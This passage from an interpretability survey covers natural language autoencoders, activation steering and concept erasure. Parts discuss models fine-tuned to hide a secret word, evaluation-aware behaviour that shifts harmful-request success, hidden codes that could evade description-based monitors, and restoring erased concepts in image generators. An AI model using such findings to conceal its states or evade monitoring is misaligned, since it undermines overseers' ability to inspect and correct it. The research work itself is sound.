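Subtracting R(z) instead of the activation h matters because the reconstruction is imperfect. R(z′) − h would include the reconstruction error, which may be much larger than the effect of changing a few words. In R(z′) − R(z), the error common to both reconstructions cancels.

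Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then add the edit to the activation at a strength α:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

Dividing by ‖Δ‖ discards the edit's original length, so even a rewording that barely changes the reconstruction can produce a large added vector. The added vector's alignment with a concept direction depends on the changed words and the reconstructor. Its projection onto that direction also depends on the researcher's choice of α.

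They tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 with a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the description of its state at the line break already mentions a rabbit. In that description, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then added the resulting edit only at the line break. At strengths of 0.5 and above, the "rabbit" endings disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common. Some completions were garbled, so fewer than 80% ended in either word, and the researchers put the overall success rate at roughly 50%. They report no comparison with a random vector. The new description also contained the word "mouse", so the edit may simply have made that word more likely.

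Their other experiment is less open to that objection. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always answered with an even one. The researchers took five descriptions of the model's state at the end of the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty" in each, averaged the five resulting edits and added the average at that token. They repeated the procedure ten times with new descriptions. The edit made odd answers much more common and had a larger effect than a random vector. Every answer was still a number. However, the model's tendency to give even answers changes with the size of the reward and with small numerical differences, and it doesn't reproduce on Anthropic's public API.

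### Deleting a claim

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted claims from descriptions of ordinary text, one at a time. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked out the checkable claims, for example that the text concerns Korean historical records, and judged whether the text supported them. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the topic harmed it more than deleting an unrelated false one. The results for individual texts were so noisy that the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

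A little algebra shows what this test measures. If r = R(z) is the vector rebuilt from the full description, the deletion changes the squared error by

‖h − r − Δ‖² − ‖h − r‖² = ‖Δ‖² − 2(h − r) · Δ

If the claim added something to r that h contains, deleting it moves the rebuilt vector further from h, and the error rises. If the claim added something that h lacks, h − r points roughly the same way as Δ, and the error falls. If the reconstructor doesn't use the claim, Δ is close to zero and the error hardly changes, whether the claim is true or false.

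Many specific claims may be idle in this way. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested 1,517 claims in descriptions from Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B by replacing each one in turn with a false alternative. Only about 2% of the changes lowered the reconstruction score by more than 0.05, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That 2% is a lower bound, because a related test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing a whole description preserved 89% of its score, while masking its content words left 4%, so the score depends mostly on the description's general meaning.

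Careless editing can hide this. Dingeto compared two language models as editors, and one made an invalid edit in nearly a third of cases, usually by rewriting nearby text along with the claim. These oversized edits made claims appear about seven times as important to the reconstruction as they were.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked descriptions from four released NLAs against the source text. The text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but when Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Their check tests only whether the text supports a claim, so a claim about the model's own processing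 could fail it and still be true.

### A proposed check with a concept direction

A concept direction can be used to measure change along one direction, while reconstruction error combines changes in every direction. Suppose a description includes the claim that the model is planning to deceive the user, and v is a deception direction computed from contrasting prompts at the NLA's layer. By the sign rule for deletions, removing the claim should give a negative alignment with v if the claim was adding deception to the rebuilt vector. If the claim contributed nothing to the rebuilt vector, the projection of Δ on v should be near zero. Projection is safer than cosine here because the cosine of a very short Δ may be mostly noise.

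A negative result does not show that the model's state contained deception. Once the verbalizer has written the description, Δ depends only on the text and the reconstructor, so an invented claim can move the rebuilt vector toward deception as far as a true one can. The test therefore also needs the projection of h itself. In this made-up example, every vector has length 1 and honest prompts have a projection of about 0.10.

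| Projection of h | Rebuilt with the claim | Rebuilt without it | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.10 | The claim supplied something that the activation contains |
| 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.10 | The claim supplied something that the activation lacks |
| 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.37 | The claim was idle, and other words supplied the concept |

The deletion lowers the projection by 0.28 in the top two rows, although the claim fits the activation in only one of them.

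Two controls would make the result easier to interpret. The first deletes other claims of similar length, which shows how much of Δ comes from shortening the text. The second replaces the claim with its denial, which keeps the subject of deception in the description. If deletion gives a clearly negative projection but denial does not, the reconstructor is probably responding to the topic rather than to what the claim asserts. The direction must come from the original model's activations, because a direction built from rebuilt vectors would share the reconstructor's errors.

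This remains a proposal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report no alignment between their edits and a direction from contrasting prompts, and no later measurement of one has come to light. The nearest published experiments test related questions:

- Fraser-Taliente and colleagues went from direction to words. They steered Opus 4.6 with directions for evaluation awareness and counted how often its NLA descriptions mentioned being tested. On all six evaluations, steering toward awareness made such mentions more common and steering away made them rarer, even where the model itself never mentioned a test.
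- Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, injected contrast-derived vectors for 58 concepts at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B and checked whether an NLA named them. The NLA had learned from layer 24, but it named the concepts more reliably from activations at layers 12 and 18. Extra training to reduce false claims made a later version less sensitive to the injected concepts.
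- Dingeto compared claims with linear probes on the activation, using a small model trained on synthetic stories whose facts were all known. The probes contradicted 27 claims with more than 90% confidence, and all 27 were false. But there were 733 false claims about details the model had already read, and the probes were seldom confident enough to catch them.
- *Steerable by Design* (2026) describes a different text interface, which turns a one-sentence description of a concept into a vector for steering. On concepts it had not trained on, the vectors had a cosine of 0.41 with mean-difference targets. Training had fitted the interface to such targets, which an NLA's reconstructor never sees.

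When an NLA's verbalizer names an injected concept, it can detect that concept's direction. The reconstructor might still turn the same word into a vector that points in a different direction.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can identify an activation without being right about what it does. They imagine a description with two claims about a state, that it responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to identify the state. The second may then add nothing to the reconstruction, but if it does move the reconstructed vector closer to the original, the score rewards it whether or not it is true.

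Šekrst and Geld read the deletion test the same way. Every deleted claim was about the input text, so the test never covered claims about the model's reasoning. False claims close to the topic also helped more than distant ones, as expected if the score rises with closeness to the topic. The reward-to-penalty edit shows that the changed words correspond to something the model uses. But they point out that the edit may have worked like a new instruction in the prompt, so it doesn't establish that the original state was a belief about rewards.

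Experiments support part of the objection. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) gave a language model NLA descriptions and asked it to pick the true account of a conversation from several that differed in one or two claims. On a scale where 0% is the score with mismatched descriptions and 100% is a perfect score, the model scored 12% for Qwen 2.5 7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B. It scored 92–100% when given the transcript instead. With the descriptions, it was much better at matching an account to the right conversation, scoring 58–74% for Qwen.

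An independent direction can find information that the descriptions omit. In another of Denamganaï's experiments, a linear probe could detect from the activation whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, but the hint never appeared in the NLA descriptions. A direction could also expose a private code between the verbalizer and reconstructor. Denamganaï proves that if the pair consistently swapped the meanings of words, every reconstruction score would stay the same. But if "honest" and "deceptive" were swapped, deleting "deceptive" from a description would move the rebuilt vector away from honesty, so an honesty direction would reveal the swap.

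Such codes do occur, at least in small models. In all five of Dingeto's standard runs on synthetic data, the reconstruction came to depend on false wording, such as "market" for a story set in a forest. Training the reconstructor separately removed most of that dependence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of hidden codes in their NLAs, where paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French did little harm to the reconstruction.

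The direction cannot provide the missing explanation, because it too only identifies a state. Šekrst and Geld note that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would have produced the same results on the evaluation-awareness tests as a belief about being tested. To find out what a state does, researchers have to change it and observe the model's behaviour.

They suggest that a researcher edit the claim about the state's role and check whether the reconstruction moves. If it doesn't, the claim counts as unverified. If it does, the researcher steers the model with the difference between the original and edited reconstructions and checks whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. Before steering, a concept direction can show whether the edit went toward the named concept, without generating any text. It shouldn't be used to discard edits, because effective edits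 can have a near-zero cosine with one another.

### Putting activation differences into words

The verbalizer can also describe an edit directly, without anyone choosing a concept in advance. Verbalizers train only on whole activations, so it was unclear whether this would work. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested it, starting with the analogy arithmetic that Mikolov and colleagues had used on word vectors. For "Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to Norway", the verbalizer would describe "Greece" minus "Athens" plus "Oslo".

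Across four models, 80–87% of the descriptions included the fourth word, and almost none included the subtracted one. The fourth word still appeared in 77–82% of descriptions when the researchers kept only analogies where the third word alone never produced it. The verbalizers therefore respond to the sign of each term. These rates are for activations taken at the word itself, and the effect was weaker at later tokens in the smaller models. The rates aren't comparable with accuracies for word vectors, because a description contains many words and only one has to match.

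Blasi Núñez and colleagues then described differences between fine-tuned models and their originals on the same neutral prompts. Each fine-tuned model had learned to conceal a secret word, and the descriptions revealed it for most of them. The descriptions worked best at tokens before the user's message, where the difference is the same whatever the user asks. A control showed that some successes were weak evidence, since the NLAs mentioned "book" for every model, whatever its secret. After further training on differences, descriptions named the right secret 36% of the time for new Qwen models, up from 9%, but only 10% of the time for Gemma 3 12B, up from 6%.

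The method was less successful with emergent misalignment. An automated investigator used the descriptions to work out what three models had learned from harmful training data, and its answers averaged 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 5. They averaged 3.6 with a method that combines several ways of reading the difference, 3.2 with a model trained to answer questions about activations, and 1.8 when the investigator could only question the two models. The NLA descriptions usually began with a text's genre and format and mentioned the harmful subject only in passing, so the investigator tended to miss it. A direction for misalignment would avoid this problem, but only someone who already suspected misalignment would think to use one.

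NLAs made for an original model usually worked on lightly fine-tuned versions of it. They were unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had undergone much heavier training, and less accurate on the fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B models.

### Zeroing and reversing learned features

A sparse autoencoder allows a more controlled edit than changing a text, because a researcher can change the strength z of one learned feature and leave the others alone. If the feature's direction is f, multiplying z by γ gives the edit

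Δ = (γ − 1)zf

Zeroing the feature (γ = 0) changes the state by −zf, and reversing it (γ = −1) changes the state by −2zf. Both edits have the same alignment with a concept direction, but reversing moves the state twice as far, which only the projection shows. Feature strengths are normally zero or positive, so zero is a natural value for "absent", while a negative strength describes a state the autoencoder would not normally produce.

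The sum of features also leaves out part of the activation. Replacing h with the edited sum would delete that part, so it is better to add only the change, Δ, to the original h.

*ESSI* (Baker, 2026) uses this kind of edit to remove objects, such as horses, from an image generator's output. The method finds features that are more active in the parts of images that show a horse. It also trains a separate linear probe on the raw activations, which can detect a horse through features that the edit doesn't change. It then tries values of γ from 0 down to −50 and chooses the weakest edit that leaves the probe detecting a horse in at most 5% of the places where it did before. Baker warns that later parts of the generator, or the text prompt, can restore the object, so the final test is the generated image.

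A probe can also stop detecting a concept that is still there. Suppose a probe adds two entries of the activation and detects a horse when the total exceeds 2. One feature contributes (2, 0) and another contributes (0, 3), for a total of 5. Zeroing the first feature leaves a total of 3, so the probe still detects a horse. Reversing it instead gives (−2, 3), with a total of 1, so the probe no longer detects a horse even though the second feature is unchanged. A researcher who chose γ so that this probe no longer detects a horse therefore needs other evidence that the edit worked, such as a new probe trained on edited activations.

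Zeroing a feature can look like removing a concept even when the activation contained none of it. Suppose two features contribute (5, 5) and (5, −5), which add up to (10, 0), and the second entry represents a concept. The activation contains none of that concept because the second entries cancel. Zeroing the first feature leaves (5, −5). The edit has an alignment of −0.71 with the concept direction, which looks like removal, but it moved the second entry from zero toward the concept's opposite. Measuring the activation's projection onto the concept direction before the edit shows whether there was any of the concept to remove.

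Delisle and Tan (2026) found this kind of cancellation in practice in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. In some models, a few extremely large entries put up to 99.9% of the activations' variance along one direction. Sparse autoencoders often rebuild that direction from many features whose perpendicular components cancel, so zeroing one feature disturbs the rest of the activation. In four models, removing only a feature's perpendicular component caused 88–100% of the harm from removing the whole feature.

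The features that do the most damage when zeroed can be produced by chance in one training run. In the worst-affected models, about 47 of the 50 most damaging features had no match in a second autoencoder trained on the same data, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, the share of the top 50 that reappeared in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models.

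## Whether alignment predicts an edit's effect on behaviour

An edit's alignment with a concept direction predicts its effect on behaviour better than chance, but not reliably. Some edits exactly along a direction do very little, and some nearly perpendicular to it work.

### Forecasting the side effects of steering

The broadest test so far concerns side effects. If steering toward one behaviour also moves the activation toward a second, the second should become more common. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tested this prediction for 67 behaviours, including concision and refusal, in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. They computed a mean-difference direction for each behaviour and steered each model with the 47 to 52 directions that reliably changed the behaviour they were computed for. Another language model scored about 128,000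 responses from each model on all 67 behaviours, using a scale from 1 to 4.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect. The typical side effect changed the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of steering strengths, compared with about 0.007 for random directions.

The cosine between two behaviours' directions explained at most 19% of the variance in these effects. The best of five alternative similarity measures reached 23%, and which one was best depended on the model. One problem is that cosine is symmetric, while side effects often aren't. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of cases. A low cosine with the refusal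 direction also doesn't show that an edit is safe, since this cosine had no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusal.

Ong and colleagues got better forecasts by treating the two behaviours differently:

forecast = (Wv) · r

Here v is the steering direction, and r contains the weights of a linear probe for the other behaviour, four or five layers later. W is a matrix fitted on unsteered responses to predict the later activation from the earlier one, so Wv estimates how the edit will change the activation at the probe's layer. Among the tenth of side effects that this method ranked as largest, it got the sign right in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was less useful for predicting size. Some behaviours are easy to disturb whatever the steering direction, and identifying these behaviours predicted the largest effects better than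 this method did.

The most direct evidence on reading edits comes from a comparison in which they ran the steering, measured the change in the later activation, and took its dot product with each probe. The rank correlation between these readings and the measured changes in behaviour was 0.27 to 0.45, compared with 0.27 to 0.39 for the forecast, which required no steering, and 0.14 to 0.28 for the plain cosine between directions. Measuring the behaviour twice, on separate halves of the prompts, gave correlations of 0.79 to 0.91, so noisy scores explain little of why the other correlations were low. These figures also cover only behaviours that the probes could detect fairly well. Even a correctly measured edit therefore predicted the model's behaviour only moderately well.

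### Why an aligned edit may do little

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, break the effect of a small edit into three factors. They measure a concept's expression as the total probability of next tokens associated with it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. Let r be a list with a 1 for each of these tokens and a 0 for every other token, and let p be the model's next-token probabilities. A small edit v changes the tokens' scores by Jv, where J is the matrix of the scores' sensitivities to the activation. The probability of token i then changes by approximately

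pᵢ × (the change in its score − the average change in score, weighted by p)

Adding this up over the concept's tokens gives the covariance of r and Jv across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

change in the concept's probability ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

Shafran and Geva call the factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Their "alignment" is a correlation across tokens, not a cosine between activations, so "output correlation" is a clearer name here.

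Suppose three possible next tokens have probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and only the first expresses the concept. The responsiveness is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4. If an edit raises only the first token's score, the capacity is also 0.4 per unit of score and the output correlation is 1, so the concept's probability rises at a rate of 0.16. If the edit raises only the second token's score, the capacity is 0.46 but the output correlation is −0.33, so the concept's probability falls at a rate of 0.06. If the concept's token had started with probability 0.001, raising its score would increase its probability at a rate of only about 0.001.

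Shafran and Geva added mean differences for 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each factor, they compared cases in the top and bottom quarters. The effect was 84% smaller when capacity was low and 95% smaller when responsiveness was low. When the output correlation was low, adding a concept's direction could make the concept less likely.

Capacity was concentrated in few directions. At any given point in a text, the output was sensitive to the equivalent of only 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the space. Mean differences had 26% more capacity than linear probe directions, which may help explain why mean differences steer better. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to the sensitive part of the space, the probes' median steering score rose by 17% to 118%, depending on the model. Their detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

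An edit's effect on the output depends on the text. As long as steering left the output fairly fluent, about 94.5% of the probability it added went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5%. This was also true of random directions. An edit can therefore move the activation toward a concept but have no visible effect, because the concept's words are unlikely at that point in the text.

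One of their examples shows how much the output correlation can vary while the cosine stays the same. The prompt was "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", and the edit added a direction for green at one token. The edit's cosine with that direction was 1 at both the word "green" and the last token, but the output correlation was 0.88 at "green" and 0.14 at the last token. The estimated effect on the model's final prediction was 3.2 times as large at "green" as at the last token, although the last token had the highest capacity.

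Shafran and Geva also computed the direction that would best promote each concept in each text. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in different texts were nearly perpendicular. In most of the models, their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 even in later layers. When one text's best direction was applied to another text in early layers, it gave less than 10% of the output correlation that the second text's own best direction gave. In later layers, it gave at most 40%.

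This is a hard standard for a fixed concept direction to meet, because a direction optimised for one text can fit the quirks of that text, while a mean difference averages over many texts. The measure of expression also counts only words that appeared in texts about the concept and never in neutral ones, so it suits place names better than honesty, which has few distinctive words.

### Steering at one layer and at three

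The effect of steering also depends on the strength of the added vector and the number of layers where it is added. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models whether transcripts came from tests or ordinary use, and steered them with a mean-difference vector between the two contexts. Steering at a single layer changed the models' AUROC by at most 0.017 in Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2 7B and Qwen3 8B. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering at layers 4, 9 and 15 together lowered it by 0.123, from 0.676 to about 0.55, while random vectors at the same layers changed it by 0.009.

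The three-layer steering also changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points. Steering toward "deployment" made the model safer, and steering toward "evaluation" made it less safe.

Each of these edits has an alignment of 1 with its direction at the layer where it is added, so the cosine can't predict which will work. Nayan and colleagues conclude that changing behaviour requires edits at several layers, but their comparison can't establish this because the single-layer and three-layer experiments differed in both model and total strength. Three additions at a strength of 0.8 come to a nominal total of 2.4, twice the largest strength they tried at a single layer. Steering Llama at one layer with a strength of 2.4 would help to separate these effects.

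Behaviour can also change when the representation doesn't. Nayan and colleagues reworded questions that asked models whether they were under developer oversight. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a logistic-regression probe trained on the original wording still had an AUROC of at least 0.98. The model still represented the distinction but no longer used it to answer correctly. Someone looking only for movement along the probe's direction would have expected little change in the answers.

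### Different directions for the same concept

Ekin and Gandelsman (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, steer image generators by editing the encoded text prompt. To add a smile, they subtract the average encoding of words such as "neutral" from that of words such as "smiling", then add a multiple of the difference to the encoding of a word in the prompt, such as "man". The cosine between their vector and the one from SAEdit, a method that finds directions with a sparse autoencoder, was 0.03 for "smile" and −0.01 for "anime".

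They conclude that one concept can have several effective steering vectors. That fits Braun's result, in which different types of prompt gave quite different vectors that steered about equally well.

The image result alone is weak evidence, though, because it covers two concepts and Ekin and Gandelsman give no success rates for those vectors. Across all the edits they tested, SAEdit scored 0.18 on an automated measure of success, and their own method scored 0.38 on the same image generator. They also say that SAEdit often made little or no visible change when asked for a new style, so "smile" is probably a better example than "anime" of a concept for which both vectors work.

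### Splitting an edit into two parts

When an edit is partly aligned with a direction, a researcher can apply the aligned and perpendicular parts separately and see which changes behaviour. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prior Directions* with a set of directions in four vision-language models.

The models had to choose which of four regions of a screenshot contained an item. Some prompts included an outdated note that placed the item in the wrong region, and others included an irrelevant remark about the interface. The outdated note sometimes caused a model to abandon a correct answer, and in 69–99% of the resulting errors the model chose the region given in the note.

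For each of 500 examples per model, Gong and colleagues computed the displacement

d = activation with the outdated note − activation with the irrelevant remark

at the last token before the answer, in each of layers 24 to 36. They then built two sets of directions:

- Matched: they subtracted the average displacement and kept the directions in which the remaining displacements varied most, as in PCA.
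- Permuted: they did the same after shuffling the pairs, so that each activation with an outdated note was compared with one from a different example. These differences also reflect the differences between screenshots.

With 32 directions (0.78% of the 4,096 dimensions), the matched set captured 50–64% of the squared length of new displacements, compared with 38–51% for the permuted directions and less than 1% for random ones. The matched set captured the most in all 20 combinations of model and number of directions. In the three models where the researchers repeated the shuffling 20 times, every shuffle captured less than the matched set.

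For the behavioural test, they took new examples that a model answered correctly with the irrelevant remark but got wrong, by following the note, with the outdated one. There were 66 such cases. The edit was

Δ = −0.25 × Pd

where P projects onto 16 of the directions. It removes a quarter of the part of the displacement that lies along them, at each of the 13 layers.

| Edit | Correct answers restored, out of 66 |
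|---|---|
| Matched directions | 60 |
| Permuted directions | 59 |
| Random, same length as the matched edit | 7 |
| Part of the permuted edit along the matched directions, rescaled to that length | 59 |
| Part of the permuted edit perpendicular to the matched directions, rescaled to that length | 20 |

The set that described the displacements better was thus hardly better at correcting answers. The overlap between the two whole sets, 0.40 to 0.51 on a scale where identical sets score 1, is too low to explain this. But that measure counts all 16 directions equally, and an edit may use mainly a few of them. Gong and colleagues found that 66–85% of the squared length of the permuted edits they applied lay along the matched directions.

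The last two rows of the table are good evidence that direction matters. The part of the edit along the matched directions restored almost three times as many answers as the perpendicular part, although both had the same length and acted at the same layers. It also raised the correct region's score relative to the outdated region's by 6.9 on average, compared with 1.0 for the perpendicular part. It restored more answers in every model, though the gap ranged from 13 against 2 of 13 cases in Qwen3-VL 8B to 6 against 3 of 11 in InternVL3.5 8B.

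The perpendicular part still did better than random edits, which restored only 7. Its score probably overstates its contribution to the permuted edit, because the part made up only 15–34% of that edit's squared length before rescaling.

The matched and permuted edits are similar partly because of how the researchers built them. The dot product of Pd with d is the squared length of Pd, which is never negative, so both edits undo part of the exact change that caused the error. The cosine between Pd and d, calculated from the share of d that each set of 16 directions captured, was roughly 0.61 to 0.74 for the matched set and 0.52 to 0.67 for the permuted set. That difference is small, and with 60 of 66 answers restored, the matched set had little room to do better. A weaker edit might have revealed a difference between the two sets' effects.

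Each edit also required the model's activation on the same example without the outdated note. Steering with a fixed concept direction doesn't use that activation, so these success rates are little evidence of how well such steering would work.

### Removing a concept and inserting one

Subtracting a direction and adding it are geometrically opposite, but they need not have opposite effects on behaviour. In *Concepts Are Distributions*, Bhattacharjee (2026) tried to remove objects from, and add objects to, a vision-language model's description of a photograph. The model, LLaVA-1.5 7B, turns a picture into 576 visual tokens, and Bhattacharjee edited only the tokens covering one object, leaving the picture unchanged.

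Projecting out a direction for an object removed the object from 39.3% of captions, compared with 0.7% for a random direction of the same length. Projecting out a direction derived from text removed the object from 54.7%. The best single direction for inserting a new object, also derived from text, succeeded in only 32.0% of captions.

The activations of a real object vary from one visual token to the next, which a single vector cannot reproduce. Bhattacharjee therefore estimated the average activation for each type of object and the main ways in which its activations vary. Filling the tokens with copies of the average made the object appear in 2.0% of captions. Filling them with random draws that had the same average and a similar pattern of variation made it appear in 59.3%, more than the 50.0% when activations were copied from a real object in another photograph.

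Removing an object only requires disrupting its tokens. In one test, copies of another object's average activation inserted the new object in 6.7% of captions but removed the original from 44.0%. A successful removal is therefore weaker evidence than a successful insertion that a vector represents the concept. A removal rate is also hard to interpret without a measure of damage to the rest of the caption. Projecting out the direction of the average visual token removed the object from 86% of captions, but the new captions kept only 14% of the other content words.

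The asymmetry may be smaller in text models, because these experiments concern objects spread over many visual tokens. Even here, one direction was enough for insertion in about a third of cases.

### What a zero projection establishes

Projecting v out of an activation h makes h · v exactly zero at that layer and token. This guarantees only that any later part of the model that reads the activation solely along v gets the same value for every prompt.

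A later part of the model may read the concept along a somewhat different direction from the one edited. If v = (1, 0), h = (3, 2) and the model reads the concept with r = (1, 1), projecting v out of h lowers the reading from 5 to 2. Other tokens may still carry the concept, and later components can compensate for the loss. Zero may not even be the normal value along v when the concept is absent, as the earlier discussion of reference activations showed.

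After LEACE, a nonlinear classifier may still recover the concept. Bhattacharjee cites work by Avitan and colleagues showing that a difference in how the two sets vary around their means can be enough.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention* that removing a harmful concept from a language model without reducing the model's usefulness on harmless tasks is feasible in linear settings but infeasible in the general nonlinear setting.

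A made-up example shows how removing a concept can conflict with keeping useful information. Suppose that a request is harmful exactly when two entries of the activation have the same sign. Then (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are harmful, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are harmless. Suppose also that each entry is useful by itself because one records the topic and the other records the kind of help requested. The harmful and harmless sets have the same mean, so there is no mean difference to project out. Harmfulness can be read from the two signs together, so an edit can hide it only by hiding at least one sign, which destroys useful information.

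The general result doesn't imply that every concept in every model is this entangled. Yang and colleagues changed the representation first, by rewriting the training data so that the model identifies possible unsafe concepts before deciding how to answer. This made the boundary between harmful and harmless requests simpler and linear removal more effective. It also greatly reduced the success of attempts to bypass the model's safety training, including unfamiliar kinds, while the model still performed well on mathematics and coding.

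### Restoring a concept after erasure

Editing a model's activations can sometimes bring back a concept that has disappeared from its output. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, using six erasure methods and 13 concepts in the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. They first confirmed that the erased model no longer produced the concept on ordinary prompts. Then they computed a fixed direction from the original model's activations and added it to the erased model's activations, leaving the prompt and weights unchanged.

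An automated detector found that the concept returned in 40 of 67 combinations of concept and erasure method. Everyday objects returned in most cases, but most artistic styles and copyrighted characters did not. With one of the two procedures for choosing where to intervene, the directions restored the concept in 40% of images on average, compared with 2% for random directions and 20% for a plain mean difference of the same length. For artistic styles, however, the mean difference restored the concept in 37% of images, compared with 24% for the directions.

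The count of 40 is probably too high. It uses the better result of the two procedures for each combination, and the researchers had already seen results on some of the test scenes when they chose parts of the method. In a new test with the direction fixed beforehand, they restored cats in 7 of 48 images, compared with none for random directions. The detector could also count cat-like fur as a cat. When people judged a separate sample, they found a recognisable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20 images, compared with 1 of 20 for random directions.

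The experiments leave unclear how much information about the concepts the erased models retained. The added direction came from the original model and could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it, so it may have supplied much of the missing information. The experiments do show that the erased models could still turn such a direction into an image of the concept. A direction computed from the erased model alone would better test what that model retained.
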